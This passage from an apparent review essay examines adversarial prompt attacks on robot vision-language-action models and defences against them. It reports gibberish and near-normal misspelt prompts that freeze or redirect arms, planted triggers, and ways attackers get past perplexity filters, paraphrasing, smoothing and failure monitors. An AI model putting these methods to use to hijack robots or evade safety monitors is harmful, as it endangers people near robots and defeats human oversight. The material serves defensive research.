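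Dorzhiev makes the same point about ROS 2, which by default lets any program on the robot's network publish messages. An attacker with that access could command the motors directly. Dorzhiev instead sent false distance readings to the language model, which stopped or turned the robot in all 90 simulated attack runs. This is harder to detect than direct motor commands because the logs show a robot reacting sensibly to an obstacle. A prompt attack could be similarly hard to detect, except that an unreadable string in the log would reveal it.

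### What open weights add

Open weights let an attacker compute gradients and run as many private trials as they like. For robot models, the trials may matter more than the gradients. For example, GCG, which uses gradients, failed to freeze π0-FAST, but a search that tested prompts in a simulator redirected it.

A black-box attacker can do the same search if they can run the target robot repeatedly, but this is slow and conspicuous. A hundred 20-second trials take 33 minutes, and someone has to put the objects back after each one. With a hosted model, the attacker can send many queries, but the provider can log them. Closed weights did not protect GPT-4o from the signs made by Burbano and colleagues, which fooled it more often than they fooled the open-weight InternVL. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o being better at reading text.

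Open weights also help defenders, who can run the same searches before using a model, and they let outsiders check a developer's claims. A robot's owner can test the adapted copy on the real hardware, while the attacker may have only the public version. But the owner has to find and fix many weaknesses, and the attacker needs only one that still works after adaptation. VicOne's chief executive says the public designs of open models help attackers study their targets. Which side gains more depends partly on how often strings found on the public model also work on private copies, which is still unknown.

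### From a wrong movement to an injury

The harm depends on the robot's surroundings as much as on its movement, as Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue. Suppose a model commands a gripper to move down 2 cm. In free air this is harmless. If a hand blocks the last centimetre, the arm may push against it roughly like a spring, with a force of

$$F = kx,$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the arm's controller and $x$ is the distance still to go. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the force is 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. With 20,000 newtons per metre it is 200 newtons, unless something limits it.

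In a factory, an arm that freezes will mostly delay work, though it may also leave a part in another machine's way. Putting a part in the wrong place can cause a jam or a hidden defect. People are in most danger when the arm moves unexpectedly near them. In their survey of robot-model safety, Li and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that ignores a safety zone.

Mistakes are more dangerous in hospitals, where a delivery robot could bring the wrong medicine and a surgical robot could misapply a tool or stop at a critical moment. These are inferences, but robots with language models already work near patients. iThome reports that one called 愛寶 moves through the corridors of a long-term care centre in Taiwan, where it talks to patients and runs errands.

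The home robot arm in *VoiceGuard* moves towards the body of a user who may be unable to move away and often can't physically intervene, so an error of a few centimetres near the face could injure them. Ordinary household tasks can also be dangerous at the wrong time. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT sometimes turned on the stove when given gibberish, and doing so in a real kitchen could start a fire.

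Even a delay can be dangerous in a vehicle, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in one second. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a model reason longer than necessary. Stopping is also not a safe default for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway. The driving and landing attacks by Burbano and colleagues targeted models that read signs, and these attacks don't show that an unreadable prompt would have the same effect.

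Measurements of physical harm are scarce. The simulated experiments recorded frozen arms, failed or redirected tasks and, in SABER, more violations of limits such as those on force. Nagaraja and colleagues inferred the danger of the knife in the microwave, because their kitchen simulator doesn't model fire or injury. On the physical Franka arm, Lu and colleagues saw dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movement. Those results cover eight kinds of interference, six of them aimed at the cameras, and the paper doesn't report how often the voice attacks caused each kind of failure.

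### Incidents so far

None of the public reports discussed here attributes an injury to a prompt, readable or unreadable. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a researcher mentions an out-of-control robot that injured a colleague's foot and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing conference. The article does not connect either case to a prompt. In a demonstration, Qu also took control of a humanoid robot remotely and made it rush at the reporter while swinging its fist.

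Incident counts can be misleading. VicOne's total of more than 20 in 18 months includes disclosures of security flaws as well as incidents. The OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) appears in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards because of the harm the flaw could cause.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because few robots yet take open-ended commands around the public. Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, told a conference in August 2026 that robots that could follow voice or text commands to do about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place were two to ten years away (Fortune, 2026). An attack could also be mistaken for an ordinary malfunction, especially if the robot didn't save its exact prompt.

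## Can bad prompts be caught before they reach the model?

A robot's software can check a command, clean it up or rewrite it before the model processes it. This looks promising against unreadable prompts, because gibberish is easy to recognise. Attack prompts that differ from a legitimate command by only a letter or two are harder to catch. The most effective filter tested on a robot model replaces each command with the nearest one from an approved list, but it also makes some ordinary tasks fail.

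### Flagging improbable text

Researchers developed most of these filters for chatbots, in response to GCG. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested several simple ones. Their perplexity filter uses a language model to compute how probable each token is after the tokens before it, and averages the result over the $n$ tokens of the prompt:

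$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The filter blocks any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. A second version scores ten tokens at a time, so a long stretch of normal text can't hide a short unreadable string.

Both versions of the filter caught nearly every GCG string aimed at five chatbots. The first also blocked about 6% of ordinary requests, and the second about 9%. Jain and colleagues consider this too many ordinary requests to discard, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other checks. False alarms probably matter less on a robot, because the user can retype a short command. Robot commands also resemble each other more than chatbot requests do, which should allow a stricter threshold.

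A one-letter typo is a different matter. Suppose each token of a six-token command contributes 3 to the sum, so the command scores 3. Tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 32,000 would score about 10. If a misspelling breaks the last word into four fragments that contribute 6 each, the score is

$$\frac{5 \times 3 + 4 \times 6}{9} \approx 4.3.$$

A threshold of 5 would block the gibberish but not the misspelling. A threshold of 4 would block both, but also every similar typo by an ordinary user, because the filter measures only how unusual the text is, and an attacker's typo may be no more unusual than a user's.

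### Paraphrasing and retokenising

Another approach is to change the prompt enough to break the attack. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each request before the chatbot received it. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack string. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, again close to the rate without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10 to 15%.

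Retokenising keeps the text but splits it differently, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The attack string then no longer has the exact tokens the search chose. With the best setting, GCG's success rate fell to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco but didn't fall on a third chatbot, Falcon.

Neither method seems well suited to robot models, which often fail when an instruction is simply reworded, whereas chatbots cope with many wordings of the same request. Retokenising could be worse. The redirection attack on π0.5 worked through the fragments of a misspelt destination, so splitting a correctly spelt "stove" might confuse the model in the same way, though this seems to be untested.

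### Voting over altered copies

GCG strings are fragile, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this into a defence:

1. A program makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random share of the characters in each.
2. The chatbot answers every copy.
3. A judge decides which answers are harmful, and the program returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

With eight or more altered copies of each prompt, GCG's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The changes also hurt performance on harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To reduce this loss, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes rewording the copies while preserving their meaning, rather than changing individual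 characters.

Voting helps only if most altered copies escape the attack. If each copy does so with probability $\alpha$, the vote comes out right with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With 11 copies, this is 98.8% when $\alpha = 0.8$ but only 25% when $\alpha = 0.4$, which is worse than using a single altered copy. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) derives how large $\alpha$ must be for a given level of safety, and shows that more copies lower the requirement. By the formula above, however, adding copies cannot make a defence reliable if most of them still carry the attack.

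This is where a typo differs from a GCG string. The average attack prompt against Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the GCG string, so changing 10% of the prompt alters about nine characters of the string. "Put the bowl on the stove" with one extra letter has 26 characters, and changing 10% alters two. The chance that at least one of them falls in the six-letter misspelt word is

$$1 - \binom{20}{2}\Big/\binom{26}{2} \approx 0.42.$$

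Even if every such change undid the attack, a vote over 11 copies would be right only 28% of the time. That assumption is generous, because the word would usually still be misspelt.

Random changes would also hurt a robot model's normal performance. Watts and Cui found that changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" in one instruction raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points. A robot has no harmful or harmless answers to vote on, so the program would have to combine movements instead. It would also need $N$ passes through the model at every control step.

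Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this to "fails with high probability", but still assumes the attacker doesn't adapt the attack string to the altered copies.

### Attackers who know the filter

Early tests against informed attackers were encouraging. When Jain and colleagues also optimised GCG's strings for low perplexity, the strings got past the simple filter but became much less effective against the chatbot. Ten-token strings did best, succeeding 52% of the time, but only 32% of them passed the ten-token filter. Robey and colleagues attacked an approximation of their own defence and found the new strings no more effective than the old ones. Paraphrasing did worse, as Jain and colleagues used access to the paraphraser's weights to find a string that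 made it output a chosen ten-token attack string exactly.

Later attackers mostly stopped relying on GCG. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The tests used several kinds of search and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and most defences failed more than 90% of the time. In one method, a language model proposed new wordings, using the detector's confidence score as feedback. This method beat three of four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

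The 12 defences did not include perplexity filters, paraphrasing or SmoothLLM, but other work has found ways around these. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) shows that repeating a malicious text lowers its perplexity, sometimes below that of clean text, though on a robot a limit on command length would prevent much of this repetition. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports that fluent additions of about three tokens get past all three defences. An earlier attack with longer fluent additions succeeded 26% of the time against a perplexity filter, but only 4% of the time against paraphrasing and 1% against SmoothLLM.

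Many of the new attacks use a plausible story to get a chatbot to comply, for example by presenting the harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's task. Such a story probably wouldn't work on a robot model that responds mainly to familiar phrases, but the attacker doesn't need one, because a near-normal prompt is already short and close to fluent.

### Cleaning up commands for π0.5

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five text filters against their redirection attack, using π0.5 on LIBERO's Goal suite. An attack again counts as successful if it redirects the robot to the attacker's task. The last column shows how much of the robot's normal success remained with each filter when there was no attack.

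| Filter | Attack success (%) | Normal success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| Unicode normalisation | 92.4 | 99.7 |
| Extra spaces removed | 83.7 | 99.4 |
| Punctuation removed | 58.3 | 98.6 |
| Spelling correction | 31.8 | 96.9 |
| Command normalisation | 7.4 | 94.2 |

Unicode normalisation converts unusual forms of a character, such as full-width letters, to the standard ones, but it doesn't remove ordinary letters added to a word. Spelling correction compares each word with a list of words that make sense in the scene. It replaces an unknown word with the closest listed word if there is no tie for closest and the two are at most two edits apart. More heavily damaged words get through unchanged, as do some words with symbols in the middle.

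Command normalisation compares the whole prompt $\tau$ with every command $c$ on the approved list. The model then receives the command with the highest score, and never the user's text. The score is

$$\mathrm{sim}(\tau,c) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{F1}(\tau,c) + \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(\tau,c)}{\max(|\tau|,|c|)}\right),$$

where F1 measures how many words the two have in common, Lev is the number of single-character edits between them, and the vertical bars denote length in characters. Take the command to put the bowl on the stove, with one extra letter in the last word. It shares five of its six words with "put the bowl on the stove" and also with "put the bowl on the plate", so F1 is 0.83 for both. It is one edit from the first command and, in the team's example, four from the second. The scores are therefore about 0.90 and 0.84, and the software picks the right command by a fairly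 small margin.

According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the attacker in these tests knew the filter and searched with it in place. It is doubtful that the search adapted fully, because the filter still removed something from 73.6% of the attack prompts returned in the punctuation test. Punctuation could not affect the robot with the filter in place, and the search is supposed to undo edits that have no effect. A search that concentrated on letters might therefore do better than 58.3%, and the figure for spelling correction may also be too low.

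Command normalisation is less vulnerable to an attacker with a better search method, because the attack succeeds only if the software matches the prompt to the wrong approved command. It's odd that this happened at all, since the experiment's rules required the original command to be clearly the closest match in the scene. Presumably the two checks measure closeness differently.

The 5.8% loss of success on normal commands is odd too. If the approved list contained the exact instructions the model was trained on, a normal command would match itself and nothing would change. The loss suggests that the list lacked some instructions or worded them differently, in which case a better list could recover much of it.

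### Is it worth the lost successes?

Suppose a robot receives 10,000 commands, 10 of them attacked. Without a filter, the attacks redirect the robot about 9.5 times. With command normalisation, they do so about 0.7 times, so the filter prevents

$$10 \times (0.951 - 0.074) \approx 9$$

hijacks. If the robot would otherwise succeed at 94% of the other 9,990 commands, the filter costs

$$9{,}990 \times 0.94 \times (1 - 0.942) \approx 545$$

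ordinary successes. (With the 95.8% that π0.5 achieved on the Goal suite, the cost is 555.) That is about 62 lost successes for each hijack prevented. If a hijack were no worse than an ordinary failure, about 6% of all commands would have to be attacks before the filter paid off.

Spelling correction would prevent about 6 hijacks but lose 291 successes, or 46 for each hijack prevented. Removing punctuation would prevent about 4 hijacks and lose 131 successes, or 36 for each hijack prevented. Going from spelling correction to full normalisation would prevent 2 or 3 more hijacks and lose about 254 more successes.

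These figures assume that every attacker has already found a working prompt for π0.5, that the attacks are near-normal redirections like those in the experiment, and that the benchmark's losses carry over to real use. They also count every lost success as a harmless failure. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give an example in which "move the mug next to the plate" is replaced by "put the mug on the plate" because the list has no command for "next to". The robot then does the wrong task even though nobody attacked it, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

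Whether 62 failures are worse than one hijack depends on the robot. If it sorts parcels behind a fence, a wrong movement may do little more harm than a failure, and 545 failures would be a serious disruption. If it works next to a patient, one hijack could be far worse than 62 requests to repeat a command.

The benchmark probably understates how well normalisation would work with real users. Every normal command in the test was a LIBERO instruction, which the model had learned word for word, so the filter could hardly improve on it. Users word their requests differently, and the best wording can be hard to guess. In the tests by Watts and Cui, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". A filter that maps both to the more successful wording would increase success.

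### Short task lists and open requests

Command normalisation suits a robot with a short list of tasks, such as a factory arm with 20 jobs. The model can then receive only 20 texts, and the owner can test each one before the robot starts work. An attacker can't get a disruptive string to the model, and a planted trigger word wouldn't get through either unless it was on the approved list. This conclusion about unreadable prompts follows directly from how the filter works, though Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested only near-normal ones.

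The filter needs a minimum score. The tested version always picks the best match, so gibberish would still start some approved task. Rejecting poor matches would be safer, as would asking the user to choose when two commands score about the same. With so few tasks, buttons or a menu could replace free text. None of these measures stops an attacker from requesting an approved task in plain words at the wrong time, so the robot still has to check who is giving the command.

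A robot meant to take any request would lose most of its purpose if it used a fixed list. The closest substitute is a language model that rewrites each request into wording the robot model handles well. Watts and Cui had a language model use scored test runs to derive 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never saying "dish". Another language model applied the rules once, before the robot moved. For π0, this raised success by 16 to 27% relative to a baseline of about 25%. For π0.5, success on familiar tasks rose from 93.6% to 97.8%, but success on unfamiliar tasks didn't change.

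Rewriting took about 3 to 5 seconds with a small local model and up to 20 seconds with a large hosted one. Watts and Cui designed the method for honest users and didn't test it on attacks. The method would probably correct a misspelt "stove". But the rewriter is a language model, and Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that such models can follow the malicious instructions in the text they are supposed to clean.

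Datta and colleagues avoid this by using a model that only scores whether sentences support or contradict each other, then removing sentences that conflict with the user's instruction. They report attack success near zero. The method could protect a planner that reads notes or web pages, but it needs a trusted instruction to compare the text with, and there isn't one when the attacker has altered the robot's instruction itself.

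### Guards that judge meaning

Chatbot developers also use text guards, which are models trained to recognise harmful requests. Karne and Balaji ran three of them on their kitchen instructions with added reasons. The guards flagged 92 to 98% of instructions that bluntly stated a harmful purpose. When the harm was only implied, they flagged at most 6%, although human annotators recognised it in 82% of cases. For most guards, a threshold low enough to stop half of the implied-harm runs also flagged about 10% of harmless instructions.

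Better guards might close this gap, but they would still be poorly suited to catching unreadable prompts. A guard checks for harmful meaning, and an unreadable prompt has no meaning to check. A near-normal prompt, such as "put the bowl on the stove" with a typo, means the same as the harmless original command, so even a guard that interpreted it correctly would have no reason to block it.

### Training on varied or hostile instructions

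Developers can also make the model less sensitive to wording. *In-Context VLA* (2026) varies the number of phrasings used for each piece of training text. Success with the original wording was near its maximum after a few phrasings, but success with new wordings kept rising until about 24. According to Watts and Cui, training on varied wording also raised π0's success on naturally worded requests by a relative 20%.

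Some methods also provide part of this benefit without the expense of retraining on paraphrases. The method in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* builds on the finding that a model's internal representations of reworded instructions still resemble those of the originals. It improved success on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Para for several models, including π0.5.

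All of this concerns rewordings that aren't meant as attacks. An attacker looks for a wording that training missed, so average success on new phrasings is a poor guide to safety. Training on misspelt commands would be an easy next step in defending against near-normal attack prompts, but these studies don't report trying it.

Training chatbots on known attacks has worked poorly as a defense. Jain and colleagues added harmful prompts written by people to a model's training data, but GCG's success rate only fell from 96% to 95%. They couldn't train on GCG strings because finding one can take hours. Nasr and colleagues tested three newer models trained on attack examples. The reported attack success rate for one was 2%, and their search raised it to 96%. Attacks on the other two succeeded essentially every time.

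Image classifiers became more robust only when developers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. Doing this for text on a robot model would take a great deal of compute with GCG, which needs about 256,000 model runs per string at its standard settings. A robot developer would also have to decide how the model should respond to gibberish. Holding still is the obvious answer for an arm on a table, and it would give the model something like the refusal it currently lacks. After this training, an attacker with the new weights could still search for another string.

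## What limits the harm when a bad prompt gets through?

A robot can have protections that do not check the prompt. Some correct the movements the model outputs, some stop the robot when it behaves oddly, and the oldest are hardware switches and limits that text cannot change. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that such protections can stop an unsafe action even after every defence on the prompt has failed. But researchers have tested most of them only on ordinary mistakes. Among the main systems below, only RoboGuard, which checks written plans, was tested on deliberately hostile text.

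### Slowing down before contact

A control barrier function is a number $h(x)$, computed from the robot's state $x$, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may use up its safety margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it.

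Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a resting hand and must stay at least 5 cm away. If $d$ is the distance in metres, then $h = d - 0.05$. If $v$ is the gripper's speed towards the hand, then $\dot h = -v$, and the rule becomes $v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.05)$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the speed limits are:

| Distance to the hand | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.50 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.20 m/s |
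| 10 cm | 0.10 m/s |
| 5 cm | 0 |

If the model commands 0.15 m/s, the filter leaves the speed unchanged until the gripper is 12.5 cm from the hand, then slows the gripper down, whatever the prompt was. If the hand also moves towards the gripper at 0.2 m/s, the rule at 10 cm gives $v \le 0.1 - 0.2$, so the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. The filter needs the hand's speed to calculate this.

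In three dimensions, a program looks for the movement $u$ that satisfies the rule and is closest to the one the model asked for:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The method takes very little computation and is well established outside robot models. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how engineers used it as an add-on safety module on an F-16 test jet.

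The rule assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it acts only every $\Delta t$ seconds and the gripper holds the highest permitted speed between updates, each step multiplies $h$ by $1 - \alpha\,\Delta t$. With $\alpha = 10$ and 20 updates a second, $h$ halves at each step and never reaches zero. At OpenVLA's six updates a second, the factor is about −0.67, so a gripper 6 cm outside the margin could end up 4 cm inside it. The filter therefore has to run faster than the model or use a smaller $\alpha$. Action chunks raise a related problem, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) applies the rule to a whole chunk at once instead of correcting each movement separately.

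### AEGIS on a cluttered table

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter for robot models and called it AEGIS. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. The gripper has an ellipsoid of its own.
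4. The filter changes the model's movements whenever the two ellipsoids would otherwise get too close.

The last step takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the robot model takes. To test the system, the team placed everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path in 16 LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 episodes. The table shows percentages of episodes for π0.5 with full control of the gripper's position and rotation.

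| Suite | Collision-free, no filter | Collision-free, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

Success mostly rose, because the arm no longer knocked things over and then had to work around them, but it fell on the Long suite. The team says the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in π0.5's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model may behave erratically.

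Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle as long as the ellipsoids enclose both. Yet 31% of episodes had a collision, mostly because of failures the proof doesn't cover. Sometimes the system picked the wrong obstacle or misestimated its position or size, and sometimes another part of the arm hit something, since AEGIS protects only the gripper.

Later filters are meant to close these gaps. *VLPSA* (2026) and *WBAG* (2026) protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. A filter that accounts only for the gripper's shape would not stop a knife in the gripper from touching someone. Moving obstacles are harder, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) presents a filter for them that covers several parts of the arm. A person's hand moves, so the AEGIS results with stationary obstacles are a weak guide to safety around people.

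None of these results comes from an attack on the prompt. SABER's edited instructions increased collisions and excessive force in simulation. A barrier filter should reduce at least the collisions, but no published test covered here combines such a filter with SABER's instructions.

AEGIS also depends partly on the prompt, because the component that chooses the obstacle reads the instruction. If a misspelt command still reads as "put the bowl on the stove" but sends the arm to the plate, AEGIS might protect an object on the way to the stove and leave the arm's real path unguarded. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the robot model's attention to guide its filter. This may be a bigger weakness, since a string that changes the model's behaviour could also change its attention. A filter that protected everything in view would avoid both problems, but it would also block the contact the robot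 needs to do its job.

### Training the model to avoid damage

SafeVLA puts the protection into the model's weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a robot to find and fetch objects in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects standing close together, a knife on a table's edge and a hot stove. Each violation, such as a collision, adds 1 to a running cost. Training then solves

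$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\theta) \le b_i,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward for doing the task, $J_{c_i}$ is the expected cost of violations of type $i$, and $b_i$ is the limit on that cost. In practice, the program subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight that it adjusts during training, so that safety counts for more when the robot is over the limit.

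The main comparison is with FLaRe, which trains the same kind of model by trial and error for success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe (%) | Success, SafeVLA (%) | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2 | 86.5 | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick it up | 91.2 | 92.8 | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and fetch it | 60.5 | 63.7 | 43.36 | 8.08 |

The paper's reported 83.58% reduction in violations compares totals across the three tasks, so fetching accounts for most of it. The limit was a fifth of FLaRe's violations, and it applies to the average, so a single run can go far over it. Eight violations per fetching run would be too many in a real kitchen.

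In a test that resembles a bad prompt, Zhang and colleagues gave the robot unfamiliar instructions and goals that it almost never managed to carry out. FLaRe kept moving and colliding, with an average safety cost of 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. They report that SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped. Stopping is close to the refusal that other robot models lack, and it would be valuable against gibberish. It is much less certain to help against an optimised string, because the team did not search for text that breaks the safe behaviour. They also published the model, so an attacker could run that search with gradients.

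Newer training methods improve on these numbers. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates from the camera image whether the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can stay safe, and recovery when it is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this lowered the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

### Stopping a robot that behaves oddly

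A runtime monitor watches the robot and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) does this from inside the model. At each step, a small network reads the values in the model's last layer and updates a failure score $s_t$. The alarm goes off when

$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at that point in the task and $h_t$ is a margin. The developers choose $h_t$ with a method called conformal prediction. If they accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs, the method guarantees at most that many, as long as new runs resemble the ones used to set the margin. It promises nothing about how many failures the monitor will catch.

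On tasks left out of its training, the simpler version of the monitor gave failed runs a higher score than successful ones in 73% of comparisons for OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO, and in 80% for π0-FAST. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor is therefore useful for calling a person to help, but too weak to be the only safeguard when a robot arm works near a patient.

A reworded instruction is enough to undermine the guarantee. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, ran π0 on a physical arm with clutter, new objects and rephrased commands. They scored the monitors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. SAFE scored 0.41, and retraining and recalibrating it on altered scenes and commands raised this to 0.54. An alarm that always goes off would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With π0-FAST, the improved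 monitor scored 0.81, above the constant alarm's 0.77. The rephrased commands weren't written as attacks, and an attacker's text could move a run further from the data used to train and calibrate the monitor.

Monitors should work best against attacks that make a robot visibly fail. *FailureSpot* (2026) looks for moments when the robot misses its target, sits idle, gets stuck or moves at random, and GCG attacks on OpenVLA cause this kind of behaviour. A frozen arm is easy to detect even without a neural network. Since Grant and colleagues could use a model's internal activity to distinguish types of prompt, a monitor trained on gibberish would probably detect it. But an attacker with the weights of both the model and the monitor could search for a string that works against both.

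*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) provides the only test here of an attacker who knows about the monitor, and that attack used images. The monitor checks whether the robot's appearance in the camera image agrees with its joint sensors. When the attacker optimised a patch to both disrupt OpenVLA and avoid detection, the patch could do only one of the two. The versions that escaped the monitor were hardly more harmful than random noise. This is encouraging, but it won't carry over to prompts, because a text attack doesn't alter the image, which still agrees with the joint sensors. *ActFovea* (2026) likewise covers disturbances to images, timing and movements, but not text.

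### The right movement with the wrong object

The main limit of all these defences is that a harmful run can look like a good one. When the redirection attack by Puthumanaillam and colleagues works, the arm carries the bowl to the plate at normal speed and hits nothing. A barrier filter would not intervene, and a failure monitor may even detect signs of success, because the robot is completing the attacker's task. *TMT* shows the same problem with a planted trigger. The robot leaves the soup and tomato sauce it should have packed, and neatly picks up and carries a box marked as toxic.

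*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the safety of a robot's actions from the safety of its decisions. Limits on distance and force address only the actions. Stopping a robot from bringing a patient the wrong medicine requires a way to check which medicine is right.

For a robot with a fixed list of jobs, that knowledge could come from the job record. If the approved task is to put the bowl on the stove, a filter could allow contact with the bowl and the stove and treat everything else as an obstacle, so the redirected arm would stop short of the plate. The filter would work even if the attack came through the model's own weights, but it needs reliable object recognition and a record of the task that the attacker can't edit. It would not stop the robot from doing the right task at the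 wrong time, such as turning on the stove in an empty house.

### Checking a plan against safety rules

RoboGuard tries to catch a planner's bad decisions before the robot acts on them. A team that included several of the people behind the *Science Robotics* paper discussed below introduced it in 2025. It works in two stages:

1. A separate language model reads general rules, such as "don't harm people", together with a map of what is around the robot. It turns them into precise conditions for this place. If someone is standing in room 3, a condition might be "never enter room 3". This model doesn't see the user's prompt, so a hostile prompt can't talk it out of the rules.
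2. A program compares the planner's steps with the conditions, which it writes in temporal logic, a notation for statements like "never" and "not until". If they conflict, it builds a plan that obeys the conditions and otherwise stays as close as it can to the original.

The developers attacked the planner with prompts designed to get past its refusals. The robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5% with it. It carried out safe plans about as well as before. In their tests, the guard still worked against attackers who knew about it. That's the best result against hostile text in this section, but the prompts were readable persuasion aimed at a planner, not unreadable strings aimed at a robot model.

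The second stage doesn't depend on how the prompt was written, so an unreadable prompt that reaches the planner should work no better than a readable one. OpenVLA, however, produces no plan, so neither RoboGuard nor PROTEA, the plan checker meant for planted triggers, has anything to check. If a planner hands approved steps to a robot model, the model can still carry out the wrong step. And if the cameras miss a person, that person won't appear on the map, and the guard will write no condition to protect them.

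### Safety that depends on the surroundings

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered guardrails that take account of context. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but the same robot movement can be harmless in one situation and terrible in another. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

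They recommend written rules in the instructions that an AI system always receives, safety checks at several stages, and training data that shows which actions are safe in which situations. The written rules suit planners but would do little for a model like π0.5, which carried out its task even when Grant and colleagues told it not to. For such models, protection has to come from the checks and the training data.

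To stop the hot water, a check would have to detect the hand, recognize that the kettle is hot and predict where the water will go, all before the kettle tilts. Seeing well enough is already difficult. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters that take their rules in words. They worked best when a simulator supplied the exact position of everything. With images instead, collision rates stayed high in two of the tasks, grabbing and wiping.

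Speed is the other difficulty. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s covers a metre while a large model spends two seconds computing. It is probably best to have a slow model set the rules, such as "keep the kettle away from the child", and a fast barrier filter enforce them. The slow model should get its facts from sensors, not from the prompt it is meant to guard against.

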